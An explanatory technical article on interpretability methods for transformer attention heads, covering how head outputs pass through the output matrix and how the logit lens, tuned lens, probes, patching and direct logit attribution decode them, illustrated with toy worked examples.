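# Decoding single attention heads through the model's output projection or with trained probes

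## Attention heads, the residual stream and the tools for reading them

Almost all current language models are transformers, as are the vision-language models that accept images along with text. A transformer is a neural network made of a stack of layers, each containing a set of small units called attention heads. A head moves information from some positions in the input to another position, where it produces a vector, a long list of unlabeled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have several methods for turning such a vector into words, and two of them give different readings of the same heads.

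A counting task makes the difference concrete. Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 784 heads, white images with a few black dots and asked how many dots there were. Two of the heads that affected the answer were head 23 in layer 19 and head 26 in layer 26, or L19H23 and L26H26 for short. When the researchers decoded an example of each head's output with a method of their own, HeadLens, the top-ranked token both times was the Chinese character for "three". They also compared HeadLens with an older method, Attention Lens, on images of coloured polygons. The two methods agreed on L26H26 and its two neighbours. Elsewhere they parted: under HeadLens few heads yielded the model's answer, while under Attention Lens most did, above all from layer 14 upward. So a head can be active while the model counts, and whether its output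 amounts to "three" can depend on the decoder. (The comparison gives averages over all heads and does not single out one disputed head on a dot image, though averages that far apart leave room for a great many.)

Choosing between the decoders requires knowing a little about what a head outputs, where that output goes, and how the model turns vectors into words.

### Tokens and the residual stream

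A transformer works on tokens. A text token is a word or a piece of one, and an image token is a small patch or a group of neighbouring patches. A separate image encoder converts each image token into a vector the same size as a text token's. Text and image tokens form one sequence, and the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in it. For a text token, this vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table.

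Each layer changes the residual stream by adding to it. First the attention heads add their outputs. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position on its own, adds its output. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at one position on entry to layer $\ell$, and $p_h$ for the vector that head $h$ adds there, the update in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, comes to

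$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h p_h, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}}).$$

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Without this additive structure, it would make little sense to ask what one of the model's 784 heads contributes.

The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before a block or the final output matrix uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that, for a fixed input, an affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector) with one overall scaling factor approximates this step well, which is why most treatments drop it from the notation.

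MLPs never mix positions. If the information about the dots sits at the image positions and the model answers from the last position of the prompt, only attention heads can carry the count from one to the other.

### What a head computes

An attention head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value matrix determines what information it takes from them.

At each position $t$ the head multiplies the (normalised) residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t = x_t W_Q$, a key $k_t = x_t W_K$ and a value $v_t = x_t W_V$. These are short vectors, of length $d_{\text{head}}$. The head then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

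$$a_{t,s} = \text{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The softmax function takes a list of scores, raises $e$ to the power of each, and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head activation is the weighted sum of the values:

$$z_h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s.$$

If a head at the last position puts half its weight on each of two image patches, $z_h$ is the average of those two patches' value vectors. The weights alone would show which patches the head attended to, but not what information the value vectors carried, which could be colour, position, number or nothing useful.

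The head activation is too short to add to the residual stream. The model's output matrix $W_O$ does the conversion. In the standard formula, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, restate, the layer lines up the activations of all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Each head meets only its own block of rows in that matrix, the head slice $W_O^h$, and the product is the head write:

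$$p_h = z_h W_O^h.$$

Vectors here are rows, so a matrix stands to the right of the vector it acts on. Some papers use column vectors and write the same product as $W_O^h z_h$, with the matrix transposed. The sizes below are for the counting model and for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much interpretability work began.

| Symbol | Meaning | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
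| | Layers × heads per layer | 12 × 12 = 144 | 28 × 28 = 784 |
| $d_{\text{head}}$ | Length of a head activation | 64 | 128 |
| $d_{\text{model}}$ | Length of the residual stream | 768 | 3,584 |
| $z_h$ | Head activation | 1 × 64 | 1 × 128 |
| $W_O^h$ | Head slice of the output matrix | 64 × 768 | 128 × 3,584 |
| $p_h$ | Head write | 1 × 768 | 1 × 3,584 |
| $W_U$ | Unembedding | 768 × about 50,000 | 3,584 × 152,064 |

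In both models $d_{\text{model}}$ is the number of heads per layer times $d_{\text{head}}$.

### From a vector to a word

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

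Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two logits is more informative than either logit alone. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, a guide to the TransformerLens software library for inspecting GPT-style models, Neel Nanda gives GPT-2 Small a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary then hands a bottle of milk to someone. The logit for "John" exceeds the logit for "Mary" by 4.276, so the model assigns "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary" ($e^{4.276} \approx 72$). When John is the giver, the difference is −2.738, and "Mary" is about 15 times as likely as "John".

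The unembedding is the only part of the model that converts vectors into scores over tokens. It is suited to vectors from the final layer, and the decoding methods differ largely in how they transform other vectors so that it can be applied to them.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist tried the simplest option, which is to apply the unembedding early. This is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after some intermediate layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

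$$q_{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\big).$$

In effect, it zeroes out everything the later layers would have added. Che and colleagues used it on the counting model, at the position that produces the answer. The correct number began to appear among the ten highest-scoring tokens between layers 19 and 26, and it ranked first by layers 27 and 28.

The logit lens does not always work well. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They point to two causes. Later layers may add vectors whose average is far from zero, and the model may depend on that constant. Intermediate layers may also represent the same feature along different directions from the final layer, a problem they call representational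 drift.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a translator before the unembedding. The translator for layer $\ell$ is an affine map with a $d_{\text{model}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ matrix $A_{\ell}$ and a constant vector $b_{\ell}$:

$$q_{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^{\ell} A_{\ell} + b_{\ell})\, W_U\big).$$

The matrix corrects for the drift and the constant stands in for the average of what later layers add. Training leaves the model itself frozen. Each translator starts as the identity, so the tuned lens begins life as the logit lens, and training then adjusts it to bring $q_{\ell}$ as close as possible to the model's own final distribution $p$. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over many tokens of text:

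$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_{\ell}) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_{\ell}(v)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q_{\ell}$ gives low probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.9 and "four" 0.1, and a lens gives each 0.5, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.51, so KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments and is not a true distance. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's average token probabilities diverged from those of the model's own output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removed most of the logit lens's bias and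 predicted the next token better at every depth.

It is less clear how far the translator can be trusted. It is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so Belrose and colleagues argue that training does not reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. They also found that directions in the residual stream that strongly influenced the tuned lens tended to strongly influence the model. But because the translator is trained to match the final prediction, it may arrive at that prediction too early. Barez and colleagues warn that the learned maps can hide intermediate steps of a computation, and they cite 2026 work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the tuned lens skipped such steps more than the logit lens did. This concern is greater when the vector being decoded comes from a single head.

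### Probes, circuits and interventions

A lens outputs a distribution over the whole vocabulary. Researchers often have a narrower question, such as whether a vector contains the number of dots in an image, and usually answer it with a linear probe. This is a classifier of the form $g(xW + b)$, where $x$ is the vector, $W$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ is typically a softmax. For example, one might collect residual-stream vectors for a thousand images, label each with its dot count, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the count can be recovered from the vector, but not that the model uses it. Che and colleagues note that on very simple synthetic images, a linear probe can exceed 99% counting accuracy before the vision-language model has processed the input.

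To find out what the model uses, researchers change something inside it and watch the output. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. In the store example, Nanda ran GPT-2 Small on the version where John is the giver, copied in the residual stream from the other version at one layer and one position, and measured how much of the original preference for "John" came back. He repeated this for each layer and position and found that the decisive information stays at the second mention of a name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last position. Che and colleagues used pairs of images, such as three dots and five dots in otherwise the same layout. They replaced one head's output at a time and recorded the change in the logit difference between the two answers. Only 43 of the 784 heads changed it by more than their threshold of 0.05.

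Ablation removes a component's output and measures what gets worse, without needing a second input. The simplest version sets the output to zero. When TransformerLens' demonstration code zeroes the values of a single head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the model's loss on a sentence (the average negative log probability of the actual next token) rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical probability of the right token drops from about 1.8% to 0.4%. Part of such a drop may come from the zero itself, since later layers may never have received an all-zero output from that head in training. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng note that this reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk of activations that never occur in normal operation.

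These experiments usually aim to find a circuit, a small set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. In the textbook example, the circuit has two heads, and the text already contains "Michael Jordan". The first head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. When "Michael" appears again, the second head, in a later layer, attends to the token marked "Michael", which is "Jordan", and raises the logit for "Jordan". Researchers know each head's role in this example and can check it by patching or ablation. They have no such account of the 43 candidate heads in the counting model, so they use decoders to form hypotheses about what each one contributes.

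The logit lens and tuned lens are designed to decode the full residual stream, but a single head contributes only a small part of it. HeadLens multiplies the head's activation by its slice of $W_O$, then applies a translator shared by all heads in the layer, followed by the model's unembedding. Attention Lens trains a separate map for each head, from the head's output to a distribution over the vocabulary, to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

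## What one head adds to the residual stream

HeadLens treats the product of one head's activation and its slice of $W_O$ as that head's contribution. Ordinary model code multiplies all the layer's activations by $W_O$ at once, but a few lines of algebra show that part of the result still belongs to each head alone. They also show why the activation should be multiplied by its slice before it is decoded.

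### Splitting the output matrix

Suppose a layer has $H$ heads. Placed end to end, their activations form one long row vector, $[z_1, \dots, z_H]$. Each entry of the product with $W_O$ is a sum over the rows of $W_O$, with one term per row. The first $d_{\text{head}}$ terms involve only head 1's activation and the first $d_{\text{head}}$ rows, the next $d_{\text{head}}$ terms only head 2's, and so on. Grouping the terms by head gives

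$$[z_1, \dots, z_H]\, W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} z_h W_O^h = \sum_{h=1}^{H} p_h.$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) made this identity a standard starting point for work on attention heads. They explain that programmers prefer the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster, but that the separate form is better for understanding the model. They do not claim to have discovered the identity, and say that most of their mathematical observations appear, at least implicitly, in earlier work.

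Zero-padding is another way to isolate a head. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, put one head's activation in its usual place in a long vector, fill the other places with zeros, and multiply by the entire output matrix:

$$[0, \dots, z_h, \dots, 0]\, W_O = z_h W_O^h.$$

The zeros remove the contribution of every row outside the head's slice, so both procedures give the same head write, even when papers describe them differently.

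Katz and Belinkov suggest thinking of each entry of $z_h$ as the coefficient on one row of the slice, which makes the head write a weighted sum of the rows. A head in GPT-2 Small has 64 fixed rows, so its writes lie in a subspace with at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the limit is 128 of 3,584. Elhage and colleagues point out that when subspaces are this small, two heads can easily write to entirely separate subspaces and never interact.

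The write also splits by source position. The head activation is a weighted sum of value vectors, and multiplying by the slice preserves sums, so

$$p_h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s W_O^h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, x_s W_V W_O^h.$$

Here $x_s$ is the normalised residual stream at position $s$, and there is no value bias. On a dot image, each patch contributes separately to what the head writes. The attention weight $a_{t,s}$ scales the contribution, and $W_V W_O^h$ determines its content. The explainer *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* warns that a head can attend to the right token and still write irrelevant information.

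### Two heads with the same activation

A model small enough to work by hand shows how much depends on the slice. Let $d_{\text{model}}$ be 4, and let one layer have two heads, A and B, each with $d_{\text{head}} = 2$. Their slices are

$$W_O^A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O^B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The vocabulary has two words. The unembedding takes coordinate 1 of the residual stream as the logit for "three" and coordinate 2 as the logit for "seven". The example leaves out normalisation, the MLP and whatever was in the stream beforehand.

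On an image with three dots, both heads have the activation $(2, 1)$. Head A writes two of its first row plus one of its second:

$$2\,(1,0,0,1) + 1\,(0,1,0,1) = (2,1,0,3).$$

Head B mixes its own rows in the same proportions:

$$2\,(0,0,1,1) + 1\,(0,0,1,-1) = (0,0,3,1).$$

On an image with seven dots, both activations are $(1,2)$.

| Image | Both activations | A's write | B's write | Sum | Logits: "three", "seven" |
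|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 4) | 2, 1 |
| Seven dots | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3, −1) | (1, 2, 3, 2) | 1, 2 |

The model answers correctly both times, entirely because of head A. Its write puts the "three" logit 1 above the "seven" logit on the first image and 1 below it on the second. Head B adds nothing to either logit, but its activation matches A's on both images, so no one could tell from the activations alone which head produced the answer.

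Head B's output does vary with the count. Its fourth coordinate changes from 1 to −1 while A's stays at 3, so B alone makes the sum fall from 4 to 2. This unembedding doesn't use that coordinate, but a later layer could if there were one.

### The activation has no fixed coordinates

The entries of $z_h$ also depend on an arbitrary choice. Take any invertible $d_{\text{head}} \times d_{\text{head}}$ matrix $M$ and change two of the head's matrices together:

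$$W_V \to W_V M, \qquad W_O^h \to M^{-1} W_O^h.$$

If the values have a bias, multiply that by $M$ as well. The attention weights stay the same, because they come from the queries and keys. Every value vector becomes $v_s M$, so the head activation becomes $z_h M$. The write does not change:

$$(z_h M)(M^{-1} W_O^h) = z_h W_O^h = p_h.$$

The altered model gives the same output as the original on every possible input, yet its head activations can look completely different. For one head of GPT-2 Small, $M$ has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that one can choose almost freely. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states the result as a lemma and concludes that a head's output determines only the product of its value and output matrices, never either one separately. (This is exact in algebra. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) notes that rounding the new weights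 to the model's stored number format can change results slightly.)

In the two-head model, let $M$ swap the two coordinates. Head A's activation on the three-dot image becomes $(1,2)$, which was its activation for seven dots in the original model. The rows of head A's slice also swap, so it still writes $1\,(0,1,0,1) + 2\,(1,0,0,1) = (2,1,0,3)$, and the model's output is still "three".

Now suppose someone decodes the activation $z_h$ directly with the unembedding. Since $z_h$ has length $d_{\text{head}}$ and the unembedding takes vectors of length $d_{\text{model}}$, they pad $z_h$ with zeros. Without the swap, head A's padded activation on the three-dot image is $(2,1,0,0)$, and the unembedding favours "three", which is right. After the swap, the padded activation is $(1,2,0,0)$, and the unembedding favours "seven". The model behaves identically in both cases, so the first answer was right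 only because the chosen coordinates happened to line up with the answer words. In general, a decoder given a vector with the right length but the wrong coordinates still returns a ranked list of tokens, and nothing in the list shows that it is meaningless.

The logits $p_h W_U$ do not depend on the basis chosen for the residual stream, even though Elhage and colleagues say that the stream has no privileged basis. They mean that one could rotate it without affecting the model's behaviour, provided one also rotated every matrix that interacts with it, and the unembedding is one of those matrices. A rotation $R$ turns $p_h$ into $p_h R$ and $W_U$ into $R^{-1} W_U$, so their product stays the same. The matrix $M$ is internal to the head and leaves $W_U$ unchanged, so $z_h W_U$ changes while the model does not. There is also less freedom to change basis in the residual stream than inside a head.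 *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) observes that a full transformer block with layer normalisation, biases and an MLP does not allow arbitrary changes of basis in the stream.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) turns this kind of argument into a general test. If changing the weights alters a measured quantity but not the model's function, the quantity describes those weights and not the function. The paper applies the test mainly to queries and keys, which can be transformed in a similar way without changing the function. For example, KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosine similarity between them. Two models that compute the same function can have different similarities, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each. By the same reasoning, the length of $z_h$ and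 the angle between two activations depend on $M$, while the length of the head write does not.

Yao and colleagues also accept the reasonable reply that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the trained model. But they argue that any more general claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs.

We can still fit a probe to $z_h$. If a linear probe has weights $W$, then $M^{-1}W$ gives identical predictions on the transformed activations, because $(z_h M)(M^{-1} W) = z_h W$. Training can find those weights just as well as the original ones, although penalising large weights, as is common, makes the result depend somewhat on the basis. The unembedding is different because its weights are already fixed, and it was never trained on head activations.

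Changing the architecture can also remove most of the freedom. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each value through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary value coordinate, he writes, has no canonical scale or zero and means nothing without the output matrix. With a sigmoid between the value and output matrices, a general $M$ no longer cancels, so 0 and 1 can have a fixed meaning. Oskin trained several versions with 125 million parameters, using penalties that encouraged selective values, and judged 44–62% of the value channels to be clear detectors of some feature in the context. He used a single training run at one size. Standard models such as GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have no such sigmoid.

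### Decoding heads with and without the output matrix

The change-of-basis argument shows that a head's coordinates need not match those of the residual stream. Training could still have made them match, either by accident or because matching made learning easier. Katz and Belinkov tested whether it did in GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters.

They used 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements to complete, such as "The capital of Norway is". Because GPT-2 medium gets only about 8% of the dataset right, they kept only prompts that it answered correctly. They recorded each head's activation during the pass that produced the answer, then decoded it with the logit lens twice, once after zero-padding it and once after multiplying it by the head's slice of $W_O$.

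They then compared the 50 highest-ranked tokens from each head with the 50 highest-ranked tokens from another vector in the model. Their score is the fraction in common:

$$I_{50}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{|\,\text{top}_{50}(x_1) \cap \text{top}_{50}(x_2)\,|}{50}.$$

If two lists share ten tokens, the score is 0.2. Two random draws of 50 from GPT-2's 50,257 tokens share about 0.05 tokens on average, which gives a score of 0.001. Two random vectors decoded with the logit lens have an average score of 0.002, because some tokens tend to rank high whatever the input.

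For every layer, Katz and Belinkov made comparisons with the output of the attention block, the output of the whole layer, and the model's final output. They found no correlation in any of the three without $W_O$. When they included it, the overlap grew with depth and then fell somewhat in the last few layers. They concluded that value vectors and head activations belong to a different space from the residual stream, and that the logit lens should be applied only after the output matrix. They saw the same behaviour when they ran parts of their analysis on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

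The failure without $W_O$ suggests that training had not aligned the two sets of coordinates in GPT-2 medium. This is more informative than the overlap with $W_O$, some of which follows from arithmetic. The attention block's output is the sum of the head writes (plus a bias), so a large enough write will share top tokens with the sum whatever it contains. When Katz and Belinkov ranked each layer's heads by the length of their writes, only the few heads with the longest writes had much in common with the attention output. The final output is a stronger comparison because each write is then one of several hundred terms.

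The score counts two different tokens with the same meaning as a mismatch. It also cannot show that a head caused the output it resembles, because Katz and Belinkov did not intervene on the model. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the output matrix must be applied before the unembedding, but it does not settle whether the unembedding is the right decoder for a single write.

### Biases, shared values and normalisation

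Elhage and colleagues left out biases and layer normalisation to simplify their algebra, and assumed that each head has its own values. Real models often differ from this simplified setup in ways that affect how one should compute or interpret a head's write.

**Output biases.** Many models add a constant vector $b_O$ after the output matrix. As the blog post *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* does, one should give it a term of its own:

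$$\text{attention output} = \sum_h p_h + b_O.$$

No head produces the bias $b_O$. If $b_O$ were $(0.5, 0, 0, 0)$ in the two-head model, it would add half a logit towards "three" for every image. Dividing that between A and B would credit them with a contribution neither made.

If the values have a bias, a head's write is well defined only up to a constant. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) includes the bias in the head's contribution, as $P_h(XW_{V,h} + b_{V,h})W_{O,h}$, where $P_h$ holds the attention weights. Those weights sum to 1, so the bias adds the same vector, $b_V W_O^h$, to the head's write on every input. Deleting $b_V$ and adding that vector to the output bias would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so researchers need to say whether they count it in the head's write or in the output bias. The constant cancels in the difference between a head's writes on two inputs.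 Head A's write for three dots minus its write for seven dots is $(1,-1,0,0)$ under either convention.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory. Each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 heads but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set. The additive identity still holds because each head has its own queries, attention weights, activation and slice. However, sharing restricts the choice of basis. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* shows that the heads in a group share one change-of-basis matrix $M$, and that every slice in the group must then absorb $M^{-1}$.

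Heads A and B could be such a pair. If they shared values and attended to the same patches, they would have identical activations and differ only in their slices. The earlier demonstration on GPT-2 Small removed a head by setting its values to zero, but doing that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B would remove seven heads at once because they share values. To change only one head, an experimenter has to change $z_h$, after the attention weights are applied.

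**Normalisation after attention.** Most current models normalise the residual stream before the attention block, which leaves the sum of head writes intact. Some, including Google's Gemma 2, also normalise the attention block's output before adding it to the stream. A common form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square (and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which can be ignored here). For the attention output $u = \sum_h p_h$, this gives

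$$\frac{u}{\text{rms}(u)} = \sum_h \frac{p_h}{\text{rms}(u)}.$$

It is still a sum with one term per head, but every term now depends on all the heads through the denominator. In the three-dot example, $u = (2,1,3,4)$ has a root mean square of 2.74, so head A's term becomes about $(0.73, 0.37, 0, 1.10)$, a margin of 0.37 for "three". Without head B, the root mean square falls to 1.87, so A's term grows to about $(1.07, 0.53, 0, 1.60)$ and its margin to 0.53. An ablation experiment would therefore show that removing B increases the model's preference for "three" by nearly half, even though B writes nothing to either answer coordinate.

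**Head sizes.** The number of heads times $d_{\text{head}}$ often equals $d_{\text{model}}$, but it doesn't have to. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives GPT-3 as an example of equality, with 96 heads of size 128 and a residual stream of 12,288. When the two are equal, all the heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has 16 heads of size 256, for a total of 4,096, but a residual stream of 3,584. The identity still holds, with each slice measuring 256 × 3,584, but a zero-padded activation must have length 4,096. Because $W_O$ then has more rows than columns, the head writes also cancel completely for some combinations of nonzero activations.

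### An exact sum and a complete account

Apart from these conventions, the sum of head writes is exact. But the identity doesn't cover what happens to the sum afterwards, so a head's write may not fully describe what the head does.

The first complication is that the effects of separate heads on a token's probability don't simply add up. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect false statements by dividing the probability of a generated token among the parts of the model that produced it. They confirm that the attention output is linear in the heads, but the softmax is not. Suppose "three" and "seven" start with equal logits, and each of two heads adds 1 to the logit of "three". Either head alone would raise the probability of "three" from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. Together they raise it to 0.88, a gain of 0.38 rather than 0.46.

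Lu and colleagues work around this by measuring the probability change for the whole attention block and dividing it among the heads in proportion to $e$ raised to each head's logit contribution. The shares add up to the right total by construction. Because $e$ to any power is positive, a head that lowered the token's logit still gets a positive share when the block raised the token's probability. This may be good enough to produce useful features for their detector, but it would be misleading as a description of individual heads.

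The division into heads is also partly arbitrary. Later layers receive only the residual stream, so, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, they cannot distinguish between sets of head writes that have the same total. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that one can split a head linearly. For example, one can replace head A with two copies that attend to the same places, one with its slice multiplied by 3 and the other by −2. On the three-dot image they write $(6,3,0,9)$ and $(-4,-2,0,-6)$, which still add up to $(2,1,0,3)$. Taken alone, the second copy favours "seven". The model's behaviour has not changed, so a researcher who called that copy a "seven" head, or an error in the model's counting, would be describing how the weights divide up the computation, not a separate prediction about the image.

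Trained models may rarely contain such a contrived case, but partial cancellation does seem to occur. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some heads clear space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what is already there. Interpreting such an output requires knowing what it removes.

Finally, later layers respond to a write in ways that its coordinates do not show. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied prompts that contradict what a model has learned. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. They used the slices of $W_O$ to compute the write of each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b, an open language model, and looked for heads whose writes favoured either the memorised answer ("Warsaw") or the one in the prompt ("London"). They then took L15H7,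 one of the heads that favoured memorised answers, and multiplied its value vectors by −0.7.

The identity implies that when the head's write changes from $p_h$ to $-0.7\,p_h$, the layer's attention output changes by exactly $-1.7\,p_h$. It doesn't determine the effect on the answer, because the next eight layers all receive a different residual stream, so Yu and colleagues had to run the model to measure that effect. In their tuning examples, the change switched 86% of the memorised answers to the one in the prompt. Across all 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, the model with this change gave the answer in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised one 4% of the time.

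## Turning a head's contribution into words

The head write is exact, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it is a list of 3,584 unlabelled numbers. Converting it into tokens requires another map, and every available map depends on some assumption about how later layers use the write. Direct logit attribution relies least on such assumptions, but it also has the narrowest scope.

### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding, all the head writes, all the MLP outputs and any biases. Call these components $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and their sum $x$. The model divides $x$ by its root mean square, $s = \text{rms}(x)$, and takes the dot product with $u_v$, the unembedding column for token $v$. (Here $u_v$ includes the learned constants that the model applies after dividing.) The logit is therefore

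$$\text{logit}_v = \frac{x \cdot u_v}{s} = \sum_i \frac{c_i \cdot u_v}{s}.$$

The scale $s$ depends on all the components together, so normalising each one separately would give the wrong total. Direct logit attribution avoids this by running the model once, recording $s$, and treating it as a constant. Head $h$ then contributes $(p_h \cdot u_v)/s$, and the contributions of all the components add up to the model's actual logit. Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the vector's mean before scaling and then adds a fixed vector. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be done for each component separately, and the fixed vector is a separate term in the sum.

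This example model has the same two-word vocabulary as before, with coordinate 1 giving the logit for "three" and coordinate 2 the logit for "seven". The final stream is $(3, 1, 1, 5)$, whose root mean square is 3. Head C wrote $(4, 0, 0, 1)$, head D wrote $(0, 0, 0, 3)$, and everything else added up to $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$. The logit for "three" is $3/3 = 1$, to which head C contributes 1.33, head D contributes 0 and the rest contributes −0.33. Their contributions to the difference between the "three" and "seven" logits are 1.33, 0 and −0.67, which add up to the model's margin of 0.67.

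As with normalisation after attention, a head can still affect the result through the scale alone. Head D's attribution is zero for both words, but deleting it would lower the root mean square to 1.94 and raise the margin from 0.67 to 1.03.

A bigger limitation is that direct logit attribution leaves out a head's indirect effects. Later heads and MLPs also read the head's output, but the method credits those later components with whatever they add. Suppose a head in layer 16 fetches the count from the image, and a head in layer 26 uses it to raise the logit for "three". The layer 16 head may have a direct contribution near zero even though the answer depends on it.

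### Why probabilities do not add

Each component adds to the logits, so it multiplies the odds. Head C multiplies the odds of "three" against "seven" by $e^{1.33} \approx 3.8$, and the rest of the model multiplies them by $e^{-0.67} \approx 0.51$. The product is 1.95, so the model gives "three" a probability of 66%. Probabilities don't combine as simply, because the softmax divides by a total over the whole vocabulary, which every component changes. Two heads that would each raise a probability by 0.23 alone can therefore raise it by 0.38 together.

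Lu and colleagues get probabilities to add up exactly by applying the unembedding to the residual stream before and after each attention block and each MLP, and recording the change in the generated token's probability. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the changes add up to the final probability. The method divides each attention block's change among its heads, so the heads' shares add up too. But the size of a block's change depends on where the block comes in the model. If "three" starts at even odds and two layers each add 1 to its logit, the earlier layer gets a share of 0.23 and the later one 0.15.

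Their formula for a single head's logit contribution is the dot product $p_h \cdot u_v$, without the division by $s$. They apply the final normalisation only at the end and count its effect as a separate source. In the example above, the unnormalised logits of 3 and 1 give "three" a probability of 88%. Normalisation lowers that to 66%, so the method would assign −0.22 to the normalisation. This suits their detector of false statements, which uses the normalisation's share as a feature, but making the heads' contributions add up to the real logit requires dividing by $s$.

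### The logit lens on a single write

Direct logit attribution can score every token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranked list for each head. The logit lens also gives a ranked list, but it treats the head write as if it were the entire final residual stream and normalises it on its own:

$$q_h = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(p_h)\, W_U\big).$$

This discards the size of the write. For any positive number $k$,

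$$\text{norm}(k\,p_h) = \frac{k\,p_h}{\text{rms}(k\,p_h)} = \frac{k\,p_h}{k\,\text{rms}(p_h)} = \text{norm}(p_h),$$

so $p_h$ and $0.01\,p_h$ decode to the same distribution. (Real models add a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero, which matters only for extremely small writes.)

Head C's write has a root mean square of 2.06, so the normalised vector is about $(1.94, 0, 0, 0.49)$ and the logit lens gives "three" a probability of 87%. If the write were a hundred times smaller, the logit lens would still give 87%, but in a stream with a scale of 3, the head's contribution to the margin would fall from 1.33 to 0.013, too little to matter.

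With this form of normalisation, the two methods rank the tokens in the same order, since they divide the same dot products by different positive numbers, but they give different probabilities. The logit lens scales a small write up to the length of a full residual stream, so a head that barely affects the model can appear to make a confident prediction. A researcher who uses it on single heads should also report either the length of each write or the direct contribution.

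Even so, the logit lens can find heads that a task depends on. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models read text in images, a task known as optical character recognition (OCR). They placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. At the position just before the answer, they decoded each head's write with the logit lens and recorded the probability of the correct word, averaged over 1,024 images in the Qwen3-VL models. Replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring 10% of heads with their averages destroyed performance on the task in all four models. Replacing the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

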